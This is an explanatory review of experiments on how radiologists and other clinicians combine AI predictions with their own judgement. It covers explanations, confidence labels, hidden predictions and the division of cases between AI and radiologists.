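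Part of the extra agreement was a response to the red triangle rather than to the strength of the AI's evidence. A score of 62% is hardly stronger evidence than one of 58%, but only the higher score came with a triangle. Radiologists who saw the result at once reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold for a triangle and 20% of those just below it, a difference of 28 percentage points. The difference was 15 points for radiologists who committed to an answer first. They made few changes after seeing the triangle, so some of their difference probably reflects which findings happened to fall on each side of the threshold. Subtracting their 15 points from the 28 leaves 13, which is a better estimate of the effect of showing the triangle early.

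The two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate. Fogliato and colleagues also separately analyzed findings that radiologists usually agree on, where the reference standard is most reliable.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Result shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Result shown after a provisional reading | 94% | 66% |

Showing the result at once gained 2 points when the AI was right and lost 4 when it was wrong, although the loss could easily be due to chance. At these rates, the gains outweigh the losses if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. These figures measure agreement with the AI and its consequences, not whether radiologists weighted the predictions better. The provisional readings could in principle have been used to estimate the weights, but every probability slider started at 0% and about three-quarters of the answers stayed there.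 It is therefore impossible to tell a radiologist who was sure that a finding was absent from one who did not touch the slider.

Disagreement with the AI made the radiologists who saw its result immediately less sure, even when it did not change their answer. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the other group.

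Clinicians also often neglect correct advice in other experiments where they answer first. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, whose accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points when they saw the AI's advice after giving their own answer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists corrected only 139 of 1,384 wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up 82 of 569 right answers when the AI was wrong. This was a net gain of 57 right answers, compared with 815 if they had followed the AI every time. They abandoned right answers slightly more often (14%) than they corrected wrong ones (10%), which suggests that they could not tell good advice from bad. Neither experiment compared answering first with seeing the advice first, so the neglect may have had other causes.

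### Marked regions and comparison images

An explanation might help physicians recognise when the AI is right. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed the eight chest X-ray cases from *Do as AI say* with advice from a simulated AI. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the suggestion, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

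| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the region | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Comparison X-ray | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The first difference is statistically significant and the second is not. With three-quarters of the advice correct, physicians who saw boxes scored about 5 points higher overall. But they spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with 23 for the other physicians, and they moved toward it faster whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this reliance without verification. All the physicians saw an explanation, and none recorded a diagnosis before the advice appeared, so the experiment can't show how much either display changed their diagnoses or how much it should have.

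The boxes may also have helped by adding information. When the advice was correct, the largest difference was for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with the box and 46% with the comparison image. A small fracture is easy to overlook, but a physician who knows where to look may see it. The comparison image shows a fracture in another patient, so the physician still has to find this one. A physician with the box therefore has more evidence and can do better without giving the AI's suggestion any more weight.

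The researchers also gave each suggestion a random confidence level between 65 and 94%. A suggestion labelled 90% was no more likely to be right than one labelled 65%, so the correct response was to ignore the label. When the advice was correct, boxes had an advantage over comparison images only at high stated confidence for physicians who were not radiologists, and only at low stated confidence for radiologists. This shows that readers respond to confidence labels, but not whether they would make good use of labels that reflected the AI's actual accuracy.

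An AI's explanation can be accurate even when its conclusion is wrong, as when it correctly describes a shadow but names the wrong disease. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays, found that correct explanations of wrong advice misled them into accepting it. Written explanations led to over-reliance, but less so when a heat map accompanied them. An explanation helps practitioners decide how much weight to give a prediction only if it is more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

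### Ignoring correct advice on brain scans

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants look for bleeding on the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus explanatory annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. According to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), 50 of the participants were radiologists, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

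The main finding is that readers made more mistakes by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. This is partly because 40 scans came with correct advice and only 10 with wrong advice. A reader who rejected 15% of the correct advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice would make 6 mistakes by ignoring the AI and 4 by following it, even though any single piece of wrong advice is far more likely to cause a mistake. If the AI were right in 60% of cases, the same reader would make 4.5 mistakes by ignoring it and 8 by following it.

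Under-reliance also covers more than underweighting. Yesil describes it as a final decision that conflicts with correct advice. When the only answers are "bleeding" and "no bleeding", this includes every mistake on a scan the AI got right, however much weight the reader gave the AI. Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty, but uncertain readers make more mistakes anyway.

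When the advice was correct, annotated predictions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 compared with reading without AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right 88% of the time. But any move toward the AI is an improvement on these scans, so separating better weighting from more agreement would require including the scans with wrong advice. The design is still well suited to measuring weights, because participants read every scan with and without the AI and rated their confidence each time.

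Explanations do not always help. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a skin disease experiment, published in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Seeing an explanation before forming their own opinion made people rely more on the AI. The researchers suggest asking users to commit to a first opinion, but this may lead them to underuse the AI, since radiologists who did so in the veterinary experiment hardly used it.

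### Hiding predictions that may mislead

In the main experiment, predictions in the middle of the scale made radiologists less accurate, so an obvious remedy is to hide them. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this, called selective prediction, in their experiment on acute respiratory failure, where the AI scored three possible causes for each patient. For some clinicians, they replaced 28 of the 135 scores with the message "the model defers to you".

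The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, rather than simply hiding the uncertain ones. They hid scores that were wrong, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter. A hospital could not do this because it does not know in advance which predictions are wrong. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to a missing prediction when the filter is almost perfect. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was mostly wrong.

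| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment (share of patients without the condition) | Missed treatment (share of patients with the condition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading scores hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The remaining scores may also have drawn their attention to the other causes. A chest X-ray display that hid the AI's prediction for only some findings could have the same effect.

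Missed treatment rose mostly among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, from 30% to 43%. Among those who had, missed treatment rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test the difference between the two groups for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the misses, although it might also be expected to affect unnecessary treatment, which did not change.

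These results cast doubt on hiding predictions as a way to fix the harm in the main experiment, because it could replace probabilities that are too high with ones that are too low. If the AI hid only its uncertain predictions, a missing prediction would also carry information about the patient. Suppose 15 of 100 patients have a finding. The AI gives 70 patients a low probability (4 have the finding), 20 a middling one (5 have it) and 10 a high one (6 have it). If only the middling predictions are hidden, a patient without a prediction has a 25% chance of having the finding before the radiologist looks at the film, compared with the average of 15%. A radiologist who takes the missing prediction as reassurance would lower their estimate when they should raise it.

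Jabbour and colleagues measured treatment errors, not how much weight clinicians gave the AI's predictions. Clinicians can't give weight to a prediction they don't see, so the right comparison is with what the same clinician would have decided without AI, adjusted for anything the clinician could infer from the prediction being hidden.

### Telling readers when the AI is unreliable

Instead of hiding an uncertain prediction, the display can warn readers about it. At the RSNA conference in late 2026, researchers presented a system for mammograms that sorts cases into three zones. In the first, a positive AI result is reliable. In the second, a negative result is reliable. In the third, the AI is uncertain and the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

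| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with reliability zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of women with a negative result who have no cancer. The comparison with unassisted reading indicates that the researchers tested readers, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies. Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases. He reports a sensitivity of 93% in the article's summary.

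The test set must have contained far more cancer than is found in routine screening, because a third of the women with negative readings without AI had cancer. If half of the women had cancer, the figures imply specificities of roughly 76% for unassisted reading, 66% with standard AI and 88% with the zones. Hall reports no significant differences in specificity, so if the true figures were this far apart, the study was probably small.

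The study does not establish that readers became better at separating women with cancer from those without, because the overall AUROC did not differ significantly. Readers found many more cancers with no significant increase in false alarms, as they would if they were using the AI better. But they may just have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious, with an increase in false alarms that the study measured too imprecisely to detect.

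In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians also received a message that left the decision to them, and they missed treatments. That result may not conflict with the higher sensitivity in mammography, because the two cover different cases. The mammography figures include cases with reliable predictions, where readers could gain by following the AI, while the missed treatments occurred where the AI had withheld its score. To compare the two displays, researchers would need the readers' sensitivity within the uncertain zone, with and without the warning.

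### How to test for better combination

Accuracy alone can't show whether a display helps readers weight AI predictions better, because agreeing more often with a good AI also raises accuracy. Suppose a reader and an AI initially disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The table shows how many of the reader's final answers are correct.

| What the reader does | AI right in 70 cases | AI right in 40 cases |
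|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI in 20 cases chosen at random | 38 | 56 |
| Follows the AI in 60 cases chosen at random | 54 | 48 |
| Follows the AI in 20 cases, 19 of them correctly | 48 | 78 |

If a display moves a reader from the first row to the second, the reader gets 16 more cases right with the better AI and 8 fewer with the worse one, but is no better at judging when to follow the advice. A reader in the third row is better at judging this, but still gets fewer cases right than a reader who follows the advice indiscriminately when the AI is right in 70 cases.

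A proper test would therefore have readers assess the same films without the AI and with each version of the display, then compare their probabilities with the Bayesian benchmark. The better display is the one that brings the assisted probabilities closer to the benchmark. The test should use real AI predictions, with errors as common as in practice.

The most informative cases for testing a display are those where ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own would move radiologists in the wrong direction, as in 22.5% of readings in the main experiment. In these cases, a display that only makes the AI more persuasive should increase errors, while one that helps radiologists allow for the overlap should reduce them. Researchers would need to identify these cases from separate unassisted readings, or regression to the mean would distort the result.

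The test would also have to check whether the display changes how carefully people look for their own evidence. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to AI predictions and made less effort when the AI was confident. A display that corrected the underresponse could reduce their effort further. If the display adds information, such as a box around a fracture, the benchmark has to include that information too.

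Researchers could test radiologists' knowledge of the overlap directly by asking them to predict the AI's answer before they see it. A radiologist who knows what the AI usually predicts for similar X-rays can judge whether its prediction for this one adds anything. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, asked seven radiology residents and a medical student to predict an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax after seeing examples of its right and wrong answers. They predicted correctly in 6 of 8 cases on average, compared with the 4 expected from guessing. However, they had also seen a heat map of the AI's probabilities for the new X-ray, which revealed much of the answer.

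A display could also combine the radiologist's reading with the AI prediction. After the radiologist enters a provisional probability, it could show how often the finding was present in past cases with a similar reading and a similar AI prediction. The radiologist would no longer have to estimate how much the two overlap, but would still have to be willing to revise an answer. The veterinary radiologists rarely revised theirs once they had committed to them.

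## Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

If a hospital's radiologists combine AI predictions badly with their own readings, it could stop showing them the predictions and give some X-rays to the AI alone and the rest to the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their experiment to calculate the best division, and concluded that radiologists should mostly read their share of the X-rays without seeing the AI's predictions.

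### The allocation problem

In their calculation, the AI first makes a prediction for every X-ray, at no cost. Depending on that prediction, the decision about follow-up then goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist who can't see the prediction, or to a radiologist who can. The rule picks the option with the lowest total cost:

cost of option τ at prediction s = m × V_τ(s) + C_τ

Here m is the dollar cost of missing a finding. V_τ(s) is the average loss from errors under option τ on X-rays with prediction s, measured in missed findings. C_τ is the cost of the reader's time.

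A radiologist costs $10 per patient, roughly what the researchers paid, and the AI costs nothing. The radiologist costs the same with or without the AI's prediction, so the choice between an assisted and an unassisted radiologist depends only on whose errors cost less.

A false alarm counts as about half as bad as a missed finding. Each radiologist gave both a probability and a follow-up decision, and the researchers inferred this ratio from the probability at which radiologists began to order follow-up. The median ratio was 0.489, which corresponds to a threshold of 33%. The estimates varied widely between radiologists, with the middle half running from 0.27 to 1.26. A ratio above 1 means that the radiologist treated a false alarm as worse than a miss.

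The researchers did not know the dollar cost of a missed finding, m, so they solved the problem for values from $1 to $100,000.

### One patient under the rule

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI gives a patient a 40% probability of airspace opacity, and that 20 of 100 earlier patients with the same prediction had the finding. Because the prediction is the same for all 100, relying on it alone means ordering follow-up for all of them or for none. Their 20% chance of having the finding is below the threshold of one third, so none get follow-up and all 20 findings are missed. The table compares this with what radiologists would do for the same 100 patients.

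| Option | Missed findings | False alarms | Error cost per patient, in missed findings | Total cost if m is $100 | Total cost if m is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | $20 | $200 |
| Radiologist alone | 6 | 16 | 0.14 | $24 | $150 |
| Assisted radiologist | 5 | 22 | 0.16 | $26 | $170 |

If a missed finding costs $100, the rule assigns the patient to the AI, because the radiologist's better decisions are worth less than $10. If it costs $1,000, the rule assigns the patient to a radiologist without the prediction. The assignment changes at about $167, where 0.06 × m equals $10. The rule never assigns this patient to a radiologist with the prediction, because assistance increases the cost of errors and saves no time.

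The example also shows why calibration matters. An AI that acted on its uncorrected 40% prediction would order follow-up for all 100 patients. The 80 false alarms would produce a loss of 0.40 per patient, twice the loss from ordering none, and the rule would switch to a radiologist at only $38. CheXpert's predictions were probably too high, and Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether they corrected them before letting the AI decide. If they did not, a recalibrated AI should be assigned more of the uncertain cases than their results suggest.

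### Which X-rays go to the AI

When the AI predicted a probability of airspace opacity below 20%, it was closer to the expert panel's assessment than radiologists were, even when the radiologists could see its prediction. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists outperformed it. Too few patients had predictions above 80% for a reliable comparison.

The AI's advantage at low predictions probably comes mostly from avoiding false alarms, since cases decided by a low AI prediction get no follow-up. Radiologists recommended follow-up in 31% of readings across both main findings and all conditions, although the findings were present in only 14.7% of cases. Their decisions matched the panel's answer 73.2% of the time. These figures imply about 22 false alarms and 5 missed findings per 100 readings.

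For airspace opacity, the errors of unassisted radiologists are equivalent to 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients. The allocation that lowers this figure most also saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time, because the AI alone handles the X-rays of 49% of patients, who no longer need a $10 reading.

The best division depends on the cost of a missed finding. When a miss costs less than $100, the AI decides almost every case. At $100, a radiologist is worth the fee only if their errors are equivalent to at least 0.1 fewer missed findings per patient than the AI's. That is a large gap, since unassisted radiologists' errors average only 0.124 on the same measure. As the cost of a miss rises, the fee matters less and radiologists get more cases, but their share never exceeds 51%. They read most of the X-rays assigned to them without the AI's prediction.

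If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the share of cases assigned to assisted reading would grow rapidly once a missed finding cost more than $100. At $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would make the same decision and spending the $10 would not change the outcome. With the actual radiologists, the AI decides 49% of cases alone even when the cost of time hardly matters, because its errors on those cases cost less. The difference of 28 percentage points is a rough estimate of the share of cases that could return to radiologists if they learned to use the AI well. It is probably too high, because the benchmark for correct combination also removes errors in the radiologists' own probabilities.

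### Weaknesses of the calculation

The calculation covers one finding at a time, but radiologists read whole films. If the AI decides about airspace opacity and a radiologist still has to examine the heart, the hospital saves no time. Suppose two findings each require a radiologist in 51% of patients, independently of each other. A radiologist would then have to read 76% of the films, and the saving would fall from $4.90 to $2.40. The same patients would often need a radiologist for both findings, which would reduce the loss, but the form in the experiment listed more than 100 findings. Agarwal and colleagues think their approach best suits patients whose treating doctor has one particular finding in mind.

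Using the expert panel as the reference standard may also favour the AI. The AI ranked much lower when judged against the other participants' answers, so it would probably receive fewer cases under that standard. The researchers repeated the allocation for cardiomediastinal abnormality and with radiologists' time priced by the minute, and found similar results, but they did not repeat it with other reference standards.

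CheXpert dates from 2019. A more accurate AI would probably take over more X-rays, but it would also give the radiologists it assists better information, so assistance could become more useful too. In Amin and colleagues' theory, the choice between assistance and automation depends on the AI's ability and on how much its information overlaps with the human's.

Agarwal and colleagues also assume that radiologists would read a pre-sorted set of X-rays exactly as they read the mixed set in the experiment. Radiologists who knew the AI had already removed the clear cases might look more carefully or become more suspicious. They might also infer something about a patient from the AI having passed the case on, as clinicians may have done when Jabbour and colleagues hid some of an AI's scores.

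### Sorting cases in a fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested how people respond to such sorting outside radiology. US adults recruited through Prolific judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, earned a bonus for accuracy, and saw the correct answer after each statement. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities.

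In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. When that probability was 50%, the AI's prediction alone was no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying the AI. They therefore underused the AI even though its probabilities were calibrated and they received feedback on every case. This makes it less likely that calibration and feedback alone would stop radiologists from underusing AI.

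To predict the effect of sorting, the researchers assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that a statement is true, given the AI's message. Under this assumption, someone told that 57% of the statements in a sorted group are true should do as well as someone shown a prediction of 57% for an individual statement. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. The table shows the accuracy of people and AI together.

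| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see only the group's average probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three average probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
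| People decide everything and know only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, so the best arrangement was more accurate than either full automation or giving people AI assistance on every case. But once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This resembles the result for X-rays, where few cases went to assisted radiologists. When the fact-checkers had to decide every case, however, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, whereas the radiologists did not benefit from assistance.

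People also adapted to information about the group. In one group of statements, where the AI's probabilities averaged 24%, participants who saw this average were right 73% of the time, compared with 61% for those who knew only the overall share of true statements. A calculation that assumes fixed behaviour, like the one for X-rays, would have predicted 61% for both. In the middle group, both methods predicted 64%, because the group's average of 57% was close to the overall share of 65%.

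Radiologists would also receive mainly uncertain cases, so knowing about the sorting may not change their accuracy much, provided the finding is not much more common in these cases than in the full set. The fact-checking experiment can't confirm this, because its participants shared much less information with the AI than radiologists do. When true and false statements were analyzed separately, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20. The researchers acknowledge that their central assumption typically fails when human and AI information overlap in general ways, as may happen when both come from the same film.

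The fact-checkers' main mistake, unlike the radiologists', was overconfidence in their own information. According to the researchers' model, correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would add only 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals such as radiologists may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, the two groups could respond differently to sorted cases.

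The researchers also used the first-stage results to predict how the best division would change with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Under the best division, people would decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the model's accuracy alone.

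### Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal

In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the journal *Radiology* that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes the three models they proposed:

- **AI first:** the AI does the initial work, such as summarising the patient's health records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
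- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the image, and the AI then does tasks such as drafting the report and recommending follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could combine these models. For example, a trauma centre might have AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors read first when teaching residents.

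They argue mainly that radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer to the AI too much and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. If radiologists and AI did separate work, radiologists would less often have to weigh two opinions on the same question. But a radiologist who receives an AI's summary of the patient's records would still have to decide how far to rely on it.

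The X-ray experiment provides direct evidence only on case allocation, the model Rajpurkar and Topol prefer, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. In one version, the AI clears normal images and radiologists read the rest. The results for low predictions only partly support this version, because an X-ray without airspace opacity can still show another abnormality. The other versions assign cases by patient risk or image complexity.

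Rajpurkar later proposed a more specific rule in a keynote that *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they were unsure. Showing predictions to unsure clinicians has weaker support than the other parts of the rule. The remaining predictions would be mainly uncertain ones, which made radiologists less accurate in the experiment. The evidence that predictions help unsure radiologists is also weak, because regression to the mean can distort it.

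Rajpurkar and Topol write that assistance "does not always yield the anticipated enhancements", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, which quotes their editorial. They want hospitals to test the models in pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use, in addition to the US Food and Drug Administration's safety oversight.

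### The case for assisted reading

Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a wider set of 21 studies. They found that AI worked most consistently as a supervised second reader or as a tool for prioritising cases. AI assistance improved readers' performance more consistently than AI alone matched or exceeded it. AI alone did worse on subtle findings and poor-quality images.

They also warn against using a negative AI result on its own to rule out disease, as an AI that clears normal images would. A negative result can look reliable simply because the disease is rare. Suppose an AI detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy patients. If 2% of patients have the disease, 99.5% of the AI's negative results are correct, yet it still misses one in five patients who have the disease. If 15% have it, only 95.8% of the negative results are correct.

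This is a good reason not to judge such a system by its negative results alone, but it does not show that radiologists would miss fewer cases. Allocating cases therefore involves comparing the AI's errors with radiologists' errors on X-rays with the same prediction. A hospital would have to repeat the comparison with its own patients, because an allocation that works where a finding is rare may miss too many cases where it is common.

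*Beyond autonomy*, a commentary that calls for AI "teammates" instead of AI "doctors", also opposes leaving medicine to autonomous systems. But some of its evidence supports separate roles. It cites a study in which the accuracy of high-performing clinicians fell by almost half with AI support, because they gave up correct judgements when the AI disagreed. It also describes a system that cuts preparation for tumour board meetings, where specialists discuss cancer patients, from hours to minutes. That system resembles Rajpurkar and Topol's AI-first model, so the two sides agree more on how to divide tasks within a case than on whether the AI should handle some cases alone.

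The review by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cannot settle that disagreement. It compares assisted readers with unassisted ones, and AI alone with radiologists, but a hospital choosing between the two approaches needs to compare using AI to assist radiologists on every case with dividing the cases between them. Of the 21 studies, 18 were retrospective and only one was a randomised trial. None measured whether patients fared better.
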